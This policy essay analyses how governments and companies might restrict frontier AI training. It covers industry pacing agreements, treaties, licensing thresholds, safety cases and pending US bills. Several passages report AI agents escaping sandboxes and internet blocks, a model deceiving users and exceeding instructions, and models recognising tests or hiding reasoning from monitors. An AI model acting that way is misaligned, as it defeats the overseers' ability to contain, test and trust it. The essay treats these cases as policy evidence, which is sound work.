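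Critch's case seems stronger, partly because a pivotal act depends on trusting an AI system powerful enough to overcome every competitor. If its developers have misjudged the system, the act may itself be the catastrophe. They could also be wrong about whether it is time to act. If five groups can each act alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it must, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%. Critch's alternative fails if no government listens, but it doesn't depend on any single group's judgment being right.

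### Agreements between companies

Companies can restrict themselves more peacefully by agreeing to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay on September 12, 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his plan as slowing development rather than halting it, so that safety research can catch up. The plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

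An agreement among companies avoids the worst feature of a pivotal act, because each company gives up something of its own. It may also be the only way some companies will slow down, since a company that stops alone can lose customers to one that doesn't.

American antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, the price goes up, and a court won't accept concern for customers' health as a defense. An agreement to develop AI more slowly can look similar. Holland & Knight says the existing protections for joint research would cover it only in part. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

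Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse.

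Their suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. The companies that would make the agreement already have the best models, and a general slowdown would save them money and make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them. But some agreements are less dangerous than others. Customers lose very little if competitors agree to share details of how agents escape from sandboxes, while an agreement about how fast to train affects what people can buy and when.

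Public supervision would help with the second kind. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and oversees. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI, with published terms and an expiry date. But the companies would then need an official's approval and would lose much of the advantage of acting without the state.

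In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body. A permanent organisation could apply the same rules to newcomers as to its founders, while a private agreement between four or five companies might not. American stockbrokers already work under a body that writes and enforces rules for its members, but a federal commission must approve most of those rules and hears appeals against the body's penalties. Without that kind of supervision, an AI body would leave the leading companies judging their competitors.

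The White House Accord, which six companies signed on September 29, commits them to much less. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews among the accord's terms, but no limit on the speed of development and no formal way to enforce the terms. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

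### Restriction between states

None of this binds a developer in another country. A government that fears a foreign training run has a recognised kind of complaint, because international law limits the harm that a state may let activities on its territory cause its neighbours. In the classic case, fumes from a smelter in Canada damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, which a country that feared a first catastrophe would not have.

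A state can put trade pressure on another without going to a tribunal. The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, which slows Chinese training without interfering with property in China. The US government directly restrains only American sellers. It is less clear whether the policy lowers the danger, since it also gives China a reason to look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

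LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that keeping chips from China conflicts with a treaty, though Amodei proposed both. His treaty would ban some uses of AI, require tests before release, limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, and let both countries pause development together. If China accepted the limit on self-improvement while the United States continued to withhold chips, China would give up research that might have made up for its shortage of computing power, and would be worse off than with no treaty. LawAI therefore wants the United States to offer equal access to chips in return for the limits. It compares this to the nuclear arms treaties, which both superpowers could accept because neither would dominate the other.

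The bargain carries a large risk, as LawAI admits, because Chinese systems might catch up with American ones or overtake them. It would also work only if each side could check that the other was complying. But a treaty is the only one of these methods to which both governments consent. Still, the two countries have little more than a fifth of the world's population, and a bargain between them could leave everyone else as exposed as before.

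In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher way for states to restrain one another. If one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the expectation of sabotage would deter any country from seeking such dominance, somewhat as nuclear weapons deter war, and could keep the peace while states develop AI more cautiously.

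The threat of sabotage might restrain a government that ignores every treaty. But the saboteur judges a case in which it has a stake, gives its rival no hearing and pays no compensation. If it misreads what the rival is doing, it could start a war over a harmless training run. A state with its own frontier programme also has the same weakness as the dominant developer, because it attacks others for taking a risk that it takes itself.

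Nozick allowed a preventive attack on a country that had started the countdown on a weapon, but not on one that was merely growing stronger. A training run resembles the countdown if its agents could escape and kill people without anyone making a further decision. Fear of a rival's dominance is largely fear of runs that would only make the rival richer and better armed, and those do not resemble the countdown.

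## How a training licence would work

A government with the authority to restrict training still needs rules that developers can follow and officials can check. Researchers and campaigners have proposed detailed licensing plans, in a debate that largely began with *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper, some of whose 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, suggested that a government might have to license the wide release of frontier models and perhaps their development. It warned that licensing could impose a burden out of proportion to the dangers of the models that existed in 2023.

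Some doubt that a licence for release would be enough, because thieves can take a model before its release and companies test and use new models internally first. Some models never go on sale. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this concern, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model chiefly responsible.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes an American agency that would issue three kinds of licence. Shahar Avin's flowchart for the Cambridge research group AI:FAR, in *AI Regulation*, follows a model from the first plan to public release. Smith compared using a single licence with using several. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked whether drug approval would be a good pattern to copy.

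### What triggers the requirement

The simplest trigger for a licence requirement is a compute threshold, because a company can tell before it starts training whether it will cross one. For example, a company might use a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the chips average 40% of their maximum rate, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and reaches a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

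According to Avin, the 2023 paper tentatively suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under that threshold, a company that planned to stop this cluster on day 28 would not need a licence. ControlAI would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which the same cluster would pass before the end of the third day.

ControlAI's proposal would also require licences for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP a second, which takes only about 100 H100s at full speed. A site of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is presumably so low because a developer could otherwise spread one training run over many small sites. The owners would have to track their chips and check who their customers are.

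Avin's flowchart begins with the abilities the developer expects the model to have. If the expected risk is low, the developer leaves the scheme and follows ordinary law. If it is high, the developer needs permission. Training a model in the "very high" category would be a serious crime. Expected abilities are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but someone must decide where each category begins, a task Avin listed as not yet started.

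### One licence or several

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the chips, training the model and releasing it. If each stage had its own licence, Microsoft could have needed one for the data centres where OpenAI trained, and OpenAI could have needed one to train and another to release the model. Alternatively, the developer could get a single licence at the start and keep it only by meeting conditions at every stage. Separate licences let an official refuse release without having to say that the training was a mistake. A single licence involves less paperwork, but the official who granted it may be reluctant to admit an error later.

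Smith also describes a licence for release that depends on how the company trained the model. This would take the government little effort during training and would give a company that hoped to sell the model a reason to be careful. It would have no effect on a company that didn't plan to sell, and refusing the licence after training can't help if the model has already escaped.

A government must also choose between licensing each run and licensing the company. Avin combines the two by requiring a developer to get permission to train high-risk models and then assess each new one. Licensing every run separately would be slow, because one pretrained model may go through many rounds of reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it had deceived users and exceeded its instructions, but the company said it hoped to put the same base model through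 more rounds. A licence for the company, with a shorter review for each run that adds new abilities or tools, would probably be more workable.

### What the applicant has to show

Anderljung and colleagues suggest fairly modest licence conditions. A developer would have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. An inspector can check all of this without predicting what the new model will do. Anderljung and colleagues compare this approach to the American rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and for laboratories that keep dangerous germs, which must register and accept inspections.

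ControlAI asks for a detailed plan to reduce the risks, including a way to shut the system down. It would also prohibit AI systems that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their environment, or improve or develop other AI systems, even if they are too small to need a licence. Read literally, the last prohibition would stop developers from using a model to help write its successor's code, which they already do. A licence with that condition would halt much of the industry's current work, regardless of the risk of a particular training run.

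In Avin's scheme, an auditor reviews the developer's first risk assessment. The developer then trains a "minimal viable model", which outside testers examine before anyone builds a bigger one. If the trial model used 1% of the full model's computation, the cluster of 100,000 chips could train it in about seven hours, a short delay given what the trial might reveal. But some abilities appear only in larger models, so the developer scales up in steps and sends the testers a copy at each step. If the model does something dangerous and unexpected, the developer must stop, tell the regulator, publish a warning and pay for research into the behaviour.

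Carpenter and Ezell explain why a training licence can't work quite like drug approval, in which a company experiments on its product and the government uses the results to decide whether it can be sold. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but developers keep changing their models and customers connect them to new tools. Nobody can list everything a frontier model might do, whereas doctors can usually say what kinds of harm to look for from a drug. A model's harms may also spread to people who never used it, and several companies may share responsibility for building and running it. Carpenter and Ezell don't dismiss approval for AI altogether, and they think regulators could learn from other kinds of rules and from better testing methods.

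The comparison is weakest before training, because there is no product to experiment on.

### A safety case for training

OpenAI has published the most specific account of what a licence application might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on September 28, 2026, eight days after one of the company's agents got past an internet block during training. It called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, each document would be a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

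The guidelines begin with how the company trains the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the developer should have people and AI agents review the training tasks, and should adjust the graders to penalise cheating. The automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a grader that punished suspicious thoughts could teach the model to hide them, and the people monitoring it would lose a useful source of warnings.

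The developer then has to show that it can contain the model. OpenAI suggests letting partly trained versions of its own models attack the sandbox and every service they can reach, including the stored copy of the web, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses. It also wants a tamper-proof record of the agents' actions and a live monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically.

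*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the company's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would have to approve a run. Before they do, employees would write down their objections and imagine how the run might go wrong. The safety case would describe the remaining risks, explain how to return to an earlier version of the model, and set rules for investigating incidents and publishing the results.

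thezvi thought that following all this would be a great improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and some of the technical staff to have a veto too. He also objected that an attempt to break the rules should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That is a good suggestion for a licence, because a regulator who hears only about successful escapes will learn too late that the model keeps trying.

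The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out pretraining, when a thief could take the weights, and the company's internal use of the finished model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "development" more broadly, to include designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding its safeguards. A licence meant to deal with all the dangers that arise before release would need that broader meaning.

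### Evidence that does not exist yet

When a company applies for a training licence, it can show how earlier models behaved and whether existing agents can break out of the sandbox. It can also run its monitor on old logs to see which incidents the monitor would have caught. It can't show how skilled the new model will be at hacking, whether the model will explain its plans in readable language, or whether the model will notice when someone is testing it. Researchers at Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying a system causes a catastrophe, but nobody can calculate that limit for a model that doesn't exist yet.

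To make a safety case, engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions and in its intended use. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) thinks it is unclear how to do this for a very capable AI without first solving some deep scientific problems. The boundary is especially hard to draw around an agent that looks for ways out. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server meant for installing software, and an engineer who had left that server outside the boundary would have had no reason to examine it.

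A safety case can still be useful if it turns hidden assumptions into claims that somebody can check. Before the September incident, for example, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model in training couldn't reach the live internet. An outside inspector with a few days' access might have disproved this before the run began. The claim that the model will not try to escape is much harder to check, and a licence that relied mainly on it would offer little protection.

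### Who reviews the application and what standard decides

ControlAI proposes an independent commission. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from the companies could pay for the commission. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down. Avin would accept either a national regulator or a recognised form of peer review. Peer review might be quicker, but frontier companies would be reviewing their competitors' applications.

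So far, OpenAI reviews its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to customers. An internal advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

In November, OpenAI also agreed to give four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unfinished models, training data and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed this but said it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

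The assessors could do much the same work under a licence, but they would answer to a regulator instead of the company. OpenAI chose these four assessors, and none of them can forbid a training run. A regulator could choose the assessors itself, read their unedited reports and refuse permission based on them.

The standard for refusal is harder to write. Anderljung and colleagues would grant a release licence to a company that complies with a list of safety standards. An applicant can know in advance whether it meets those standards, and a court can review the decision. But a company could comply with all of them and still train a model that is dangerous in a way the list didn't anticipate. ControlAI says licensing should ensure that models "do not pose risks" to the public, which no developer could prove. A numerical limit on risk would be clearer, but nobody can yet measure the risk well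 enough to apply one.

A workable standard could combine a list of required precautions with a shared burden of proof. Once a company had taken these precautions, the regulator could refuse a licence only if it described a credible way the training run could still cause mass harm, and the company could respond. A judge reviewing the refusal could then assess a specific argument rather than an official's general concern.

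### One run, from application to finish

Suppose a developer wants to use its 100,000 H100s for the 29-day run. The table shows when each part of a licence could apply. The 60-day review period is invented. Checkpoints are copies of the unfinished model, saved each time the total computation doubles.

| When | Computation so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the start | None | The developer submits its safety case and the results of the seven-hour trial model, and inspectors examine its security |
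| Day 0 | None | Pretraining starts if the regulator has granted the licence |
| Day 3.6 | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | A checkpoint goes to outside testers |
| Day 7.2 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Another checkpoint |
| Day 14.5 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | The last checkpoint before the end |
| Day 29 | 10^26 FLOP | Pretraining ends, and the regulator reviews the model before it trains with tools |
| Afterwards | Above 10^26 FLOP | Reinforcement learning begins, under live monitoring and with automatic halts |

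Testing each time the total computation doubles is a natural choice because the benefit of extra computation tends to shrink as the total grows. But this schedule leaves the last two weeks, and half of all the computation, without a test. If the run continues during a three-day test that starts on day 3.6, the model will have had nearly twice as much training by the time the results arrive. Pausing the run for each test would avoid this but add nine days across the three checkpoints.

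That matters less during pretraining than it seems, because a model that only predicts text in its developer's data centre doesn't act on anything. The main danger in those 29 days is theft, and guards and encryption protect against it better than tests do. Once agents start working with tools, a mistake can affect strangers within minutes. The review on day 29 is therefore probably the most important one, although a threshold based only on the size of new runs would give it little weight.

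A regulator would be too slow to intervene personally once a problem appears during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If the problem is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. The cluster performs only about 0.14% of the run's computation in an hour, but the malicious package that Anthropic's model published had reached 15 systems in about that time. A licence should therefore require an automatic halt and have the company report to the regulator afterwards.

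Delays can be expensive. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, again an invented figure, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day and the whole run about $139 million. Leaving the cluster idle during the 60-day review would cost $288 million, about twice as much as the run. A developer with other work for the chips would lose much less, so officials could reduce the cost by telling companies when to expect a decision. An 11-day halt, as long as the one OpenAI imposed on itself in September, would cost about $53 million.

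### Taking permission away

A regulator could withdraw a licence because the company broke its conditions or because new evidence made the training run look more dangerous. A company that hid an incident might deserve to lose its licence altogether, but one that reported an unexpected ability should be able to continue once it has dealt with the problem. If developers lost their licences for reporting such abilities, they would have a strong reason to look less carefully for them.

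A short suspension could take effect immediately, with a hearing soon afterwards. To get its permission back, a company might do what OpenAI did in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' own policies already set conditions for halting development. But the company decides whether it has met those conditions, and it can rewrite them.

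Stopping the run on day 20 would still leave the developer with a saved model that had completed more than two-thirds of its training. Someone could steal that model or finish training it elsewhere, so an order withdrawing permission would have to specify who may keep it, how they must guard it, and whether anyone may use it as the starting point for another model. Deleting it would be safest, but would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

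### What a count of operations misses

The weakest part of most proposals is the trigger. If the reinforcement learning that follows the 29-day run uses 5% as much computation, a rule about new runs above 10^26 FLOP would not cover it. Yet training at this stage reinforced the probing that preceded the July break-in. Lawmakers could fix this by counting all the computation that went into a model, so that any further training of a model above the threshold would need permission. They would then have to exempt minor changes. ControlAI proposes a version of this exemption for customers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval for an application that closely resembles an earlier one and adds no significant ability.

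No method of counting training would catch improvements that come from using a model differently. With the same weights, a model may solve harder problems if it can reason for longer, or if its owner runs a thousand copies that share their findings.

Better algorithms cause a more lasting problem. Suppose they reduce the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years, a model as capable as the one from the 29-day run would need only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company with 1,000 H100s could train it in five weeks without coming near either threshold. If legislators lowered the threshold to keep up, the law would cover more and more companies, many of them doing harmless work. Narayanan and Kapoor made falling costs one of their main objections to licensing in a 2023 essay. The objection is strong against any scheme meant to last for decades, but weaker against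 one that covers only the few leading developers, because they will reach each new danger first and will probably still use enormous clusters to do so.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules triggered by a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already applies this kind of trigger to the company's own models. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, meaning that it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well as at release. However, a developer may discover an ability only after training has produced it. OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026, that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and only then extended its new monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

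On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would rise as safeguards improved. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would be useful for a licence because developers can forecast it fairly well from smaller runs. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

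The trigger could also depend on the company. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the organisation, and a rule might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. The rule would apply to that developer's reinforcement learning, experiments with reasoning and any later technique. It would exempt universities and small companies, but it would therefore miss a small company that made a breakthrough.

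These triggers miss different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. Spending or computation could determine who has to register and let inspectors in, which is a light burden if the model turns out to be harmless. Test results from earlier models and checkpoints could then determine who needs permission.

### When the model knows it is being tested

A checkpoint test can mislead the regulator if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to block a run if the rate exceeds a set level. This is sensible, but it depends on the model revealing that it has recognised a test.

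Tests can also miss bad behaviour simply because it is rare. If an agent tries to escape in one task out of 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without an attempt. A training run with a million tasks would contain about 100 attempts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model built for long tasks and saw failures that none of its existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

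Avin admits that his scheme doesn't cover a model that begins to deceive its developers between one step and the next without warning. No proposal has a complete answer to that. Goodfire's researchers plan to look inside OpenAI's models for signs of trouble instead of relying on the models' behaviour, and Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Until such methods are reliable, a good test result shouldn't lead a regulator to relax containment.

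### Regulators who need the companies' help

The government would need staff who understand machine learning, but Smith points out that most experts in the field work in companies and universities. Smith adds that a licensing body would have to react quickly to breakthroughs. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubted that governments had either the technical methods or the institutions to make licensing work.

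The outside assessments at OpenAI give a rough idea of how many assessors an agency would need. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. If all four groups sent six people, one developer would require 24 assessors, and five developers would require 120. That is a small number for a government agency, but the companies also want to hire these specialists. Company fees could fund competitive salaries, which is a good argument for ControlAI's plan. But an agency with only five fee-payers might hesitate to close one of them down.

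This kind of dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency begins to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues listed some remedies. The agency could make officials wait before taking a job with a company they had regulated, and could rotate them between posts. Independent experts could review the rules regularly, and groups outside the industry could help write them. These remedies are worth having, though a long ban on joining AI companies would make the agency's jobs less attractive to the experts it most needs.

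Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a broader objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He feared that licensing would leave the most powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, who could use the full models while everyone else got limited access on their terms. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses, and thought openness would help society defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expected licensing to concentrate the market, and warned that relying on the same few models would expose everyone to the same flaws.

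Companies that ask for regulation have given critics reason for suspicion, and the costs weigh more on small developers. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this will make it harder for others to enter the market. A licence application that cost $10 million to prepare would add about 7% to the price of the 29-day run, but more than 70% to the price of a 10^25 FLOP run, which would cost about $14 million at the same rental price. ControlAI's threshold would therefore be a much greater barrier to newcomers than the one in the 2023 paper.

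Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. A government could also publish model applications or let newcomers copy precautions it had already approved. Howard's alternative, a law about harmful uses, can't replace a training licence for dangers that arise before release. If an agent escapes during training, there is no user to punish. The law could hold the developer responsible, but the developer would then have to take precautions in advance, as it would under a licence.

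### Training somewhere else

If a country's licence is strict, a developer might move its training elsewhere. The government could then lose its influence over the training run, while its citizens would face the same danger. International standards could make this less likely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants such standards, partly to avoid a patchwork of national rules.

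Moving a frontier training run is harder than moving a company's headquarters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts of power, and very few places have that much to spare. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. A government could also attach the licence to the company, so that an American developer needed permission even to train in a rented data centre abroad. That wouldn't bind a foreign developer. But if an American company owned the foreign data centre and its own licence covered the site, it would still have to follow ControlAI's rules on tracking chips and checking customers.

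Chip monitoring works best while training needs huge clusters. If better algorithms made the 29-day run possible on 1,000 H100s, officials would also have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses, the kind of surveillance that critics of licensing fear.

Smith's licence for release could put some pressure on foreign developers, who would have to show that they had trained a model under comparable precautions before selling it in the United States. Many companies might comply because access to American customers is so valuable. The licence would put no pressure on a developer that published its weights online for anyone to download.

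## Stop orders, audits and bans in the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

In December 2026, a company could start a frontier training run in the United States or the European Union without asking a safety regulator for permission. None of the main bills in Congress would clearly change that. The closest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules for it. The department would decide later whether those rules required permission for each run.

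The choice of legal instrument matters most when a developer can't show that its training run is safe and the government can't show that it is dangerous. A licence requirement keeps the run from starting, whereas if officials can only issue a stop order, the run continues because they have to justify halting it. Under a ban, the evidence about that run hardly matters once a court decides that the system belongs to the forbidden class.

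The table shows what somebody would have to prove under each measure before officials could stop a model.

| Measure and status | Trigger | Stage | Standard of evidence | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws (enacted) | Very large models, with heavier duties for big companies | Development and release | Proof that a company broke a duty to publish or report; danger alone is not enough | State officials and courts | Fines |
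| EU AI Act (in force) | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The European market | Restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (pending) | 10^26 operations | Release | Proof that the developer didn't take part in testing | Energy Department runs the tests | No release, and at least $1 million a day |
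| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10^26 operations, including later training | Development, internal use and release | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, with court review later | Suspension for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Very large models from the biggest developers | Release and use | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass harm | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Court order halting the model |
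| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Over $100 million of computing | Mainly models in use | A listed incident has already occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pending) | Superintelligence, and "advanced" AI during the pause | Development and release | The system belongs to the banned class | New Department of Artificial Intelligence, and courts | Ban, destruction of the system, prison |

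The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's governor signed a frontier AI law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois approved a similar law in 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, these laws require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York considered but dropped.

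None of these laws lets an official halt a training run because it looks dangerous. A developer could take large risks and still comply, as long as it published its safety plan, followed it and reported what went wrong. An earlier California bill would have required developers to stay able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while the ones that became law mostly required what companies were already doing. The laws are still useful, because they produce the kind of evidence that officials would need if they had the power to issue stop orders.

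The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross that threshold. The Commission could therefore hear about a run before it starts. It can evaluate the model and demand precautions if it has a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

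But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission probably couldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model. It could keep the model away from European customers, and the threat of losing them might make the developer more careful.

### A test that nobody can fail

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for signs that they might deceive their operators, escape control or help an enemy build weapons. Developers could not release such a model without taking part in the testing and handing over whatever the department asked for, including the model's weights.

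The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated with the testing could release a model that did terribly in every test the next day. Hawley explained the purpose in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, saying that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. That complaint would justify a power to refuse release, but the bill doesn't include one.

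The duty to cooperate begins before release, because the bill covers any company that has taken steps to start a training run. A company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but nobody could order it to stop training. Some companies might pay rather than cooperate, since at the invented rental price used earlier, the minimum fine would add about $29 million to the $139 million cost of a 29-day run.

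Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to become an active one. That seems likely but not certain. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, and would also have to propose ways to control superintelligence, possibly by nationalising it. Congress would still have to vote for any of this. The bill has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction.

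### Orders that come before a court hearing, and orders that come after

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, has the only stop order on the list that expressly covers development. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's work on a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model might foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing serious wrongdoing unsupervised, or evading control.

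The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. He would normally have to warn the company and let it try to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger were too imminent. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, he would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

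This puts the burden of proof on the state, but the state is also the first to judge whether it has met that burden. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. An official could therefore halt a 29-day run for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. Leaving the machines idle for those 45 days would cost $216 million at the same rental price. The section on emergency orders provides no compensation, although Nozick would have wanted the government to pay for the delay if the run turned out to be safe.

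The bill improves on many licensing proposals by counting later reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations. But its definition covers a model that "was trained" above that amount, so under a literal reading the imaginary run would not involve a frontier model until its last day. A court would probably reject that reading, since the bill also covers companies that have "initiated the training", but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

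The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other authority to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. An official could still try to avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as the danger of exporting the model to a foreign army.

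Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes thresholds of harm much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. By Baker Botts' account, the government could block a model's release or use, which would leave training unaffected.

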